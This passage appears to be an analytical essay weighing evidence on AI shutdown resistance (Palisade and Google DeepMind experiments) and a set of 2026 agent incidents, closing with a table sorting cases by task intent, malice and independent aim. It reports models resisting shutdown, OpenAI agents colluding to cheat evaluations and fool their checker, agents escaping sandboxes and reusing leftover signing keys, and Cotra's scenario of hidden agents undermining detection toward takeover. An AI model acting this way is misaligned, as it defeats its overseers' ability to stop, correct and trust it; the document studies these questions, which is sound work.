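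*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises Palisade's later results from thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When Palisade told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and it fell to 2% only when Palisade wrote that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

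Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that the models were confused about their instructions. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in 2025, they describe running a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times in each version:

| What the researchers told the model or changed | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in the initial instructions | 7% |
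| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying took priority over everything else, and it should still ask for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown would come only after it had finished the maths | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied with the clarified instructions every time, in 500 runs each.

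The threat to wipe and replace the model is the most informative part, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when it had more to lose. The model never failed to comply in 1,000 runs, but the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%, and the model may not have treated the threat as real. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite a warning in its instructions, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

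The reply is incomplete, though, because Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown most. Thorstad treats Grok 4 as an outlier and notes that the experiment involved a single task in which no model could do serious harm. He concludes that the experiment gives little support to the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to a catastrophe. That seems right, but the fact that Grok 4 was the only outlier among thirteen models isn't reassuring if people keep using it.

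In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, a critic argued that the reply had missed the point. In the critic's view, a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths has worked out that it can't finish if somebody switches it off, and the same reasoning applies to almost any task. A model wouldn't need a survival instinct, because it could find a reason to avoid shutdown with each new goal. One of the researchers answered that a goal confined to one task is far less dangerous than one a model carries everywhere, because a developer can add a rule that overrides the confined goal.

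Both sides accept that the models had task intent and that the experiment gives little evidence of an independent aim. They disagree about whether plain instructions can keep task intent safe, and the evidence from the 2026 incidents is mixed. A firm note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in every rerun. But OpenAI's agents were told that other routes to the flag would count as failures, and they responded by looking for ways to fool whoever was checking. An instruction about what will earn a good score may be more likely to prompt that response than an instruction about what the agent must not do. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two kinds of instruction in a task like ExploitGym.

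### Rival readings of the 2026 incidents

Some people see the incidents mainly as a failure of containment. OpenAI connected all its sandboxes to one shared service, and one contractor left the internet open in tests for four developers. If this is the main problem, better sandboxes should largely solve it. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

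After companies seal their sandboxes, the number of attempted break-ins would be more informative than the number of successful ones, because a sealed sandbox stops an agent whatever its motives. If the same models left other people's systems alone when given an open internet connection and ordinary work, that would favour the containment reading. The message boards that agents built on public wikis count against that reading, because those agents were already allowed online.

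SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes a "reward hacking" operation that ended in the attack. Reward hacking would fit the agents' heavy focus on the scorer and OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside their tasks. It fits less well with the agents that risked their own tasks to help others, although many of them believed they had already failed. OpenAI could test this explanation by restoring its internal model and truthfully telling agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents were reward hacking, most should then submit their flags and stop.

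Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, sees the attack as a warning of loss of control. Six months earlier, the typical public example of reward hacking was a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs. Cotra thinks another jump this large in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. At the end of August, she expected agents to be capable of this within about six months.

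She considers it plausible that this could lead to a takeover. The hidden agents would interfere with the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, and governments would come to depend on the same systems.

Cotra feels that the attack was more than halfway from those earlier reward hacks to a takeover. Her estimate is hard to interpret because there is no scale for measuring that distance. A jump in cooperation also wouldn't by itself make agents care about staying hidden after their tasks end. But her scenario doesn't require malice, or even an independent aim at the start. As the critic in the shutdown dispute argued, an agent with a long enough task has a reason to keep its access and avoid interruption.

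Her reading has some support. On 19 July, later agents used leftover signing keys to get back into OpenAI's systems, so the access had outlasted the agents that first obtained it. There is no evidence that those first agents left the keys to preserve access.

Better evidence for her reading would be agents that keep their access after passing their task, hide it from security staff rather than a scorer, or deliberately pass it on to newer models. The strongest evidence would be an agent that gave up a higher score to keep its access, because a reward-hacking agent would be expected to take the higher score.

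The table applies the three kinds of intent to the main cases. "No evidence" means only that nobody has reported any, and in most of these cases nobody has run a test designed to find it.

| Case | Task intent | Malice | Independent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Yes, though it pursued the goal badly | No evidence apart from the harmful goal its user chose | No evidence |
| Agents that copied themselves in test networks | Yes, on researchers' orders | No evidence | No evidence |
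| Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign | Yes, for work that the operators presented as defensive | No evidence; the operators hid the real purpose | No evidence |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes, based on a mistake about how the scorer worked | No evidence; their behaviour fits indifference better | Possibly an inclination to help other agents |
| Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Yes | No evidence; recklessness fits better | No evidence |
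| Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with a similar name | Yes | No evidence; it stopped when the operator firmly forbade access | No evidence |
| Models that resisted shutdown | Yes, mostly to finish the maths | No evidence | Weak evidence at most, mainly from Grok 4 |
| The gym-booking assistant | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
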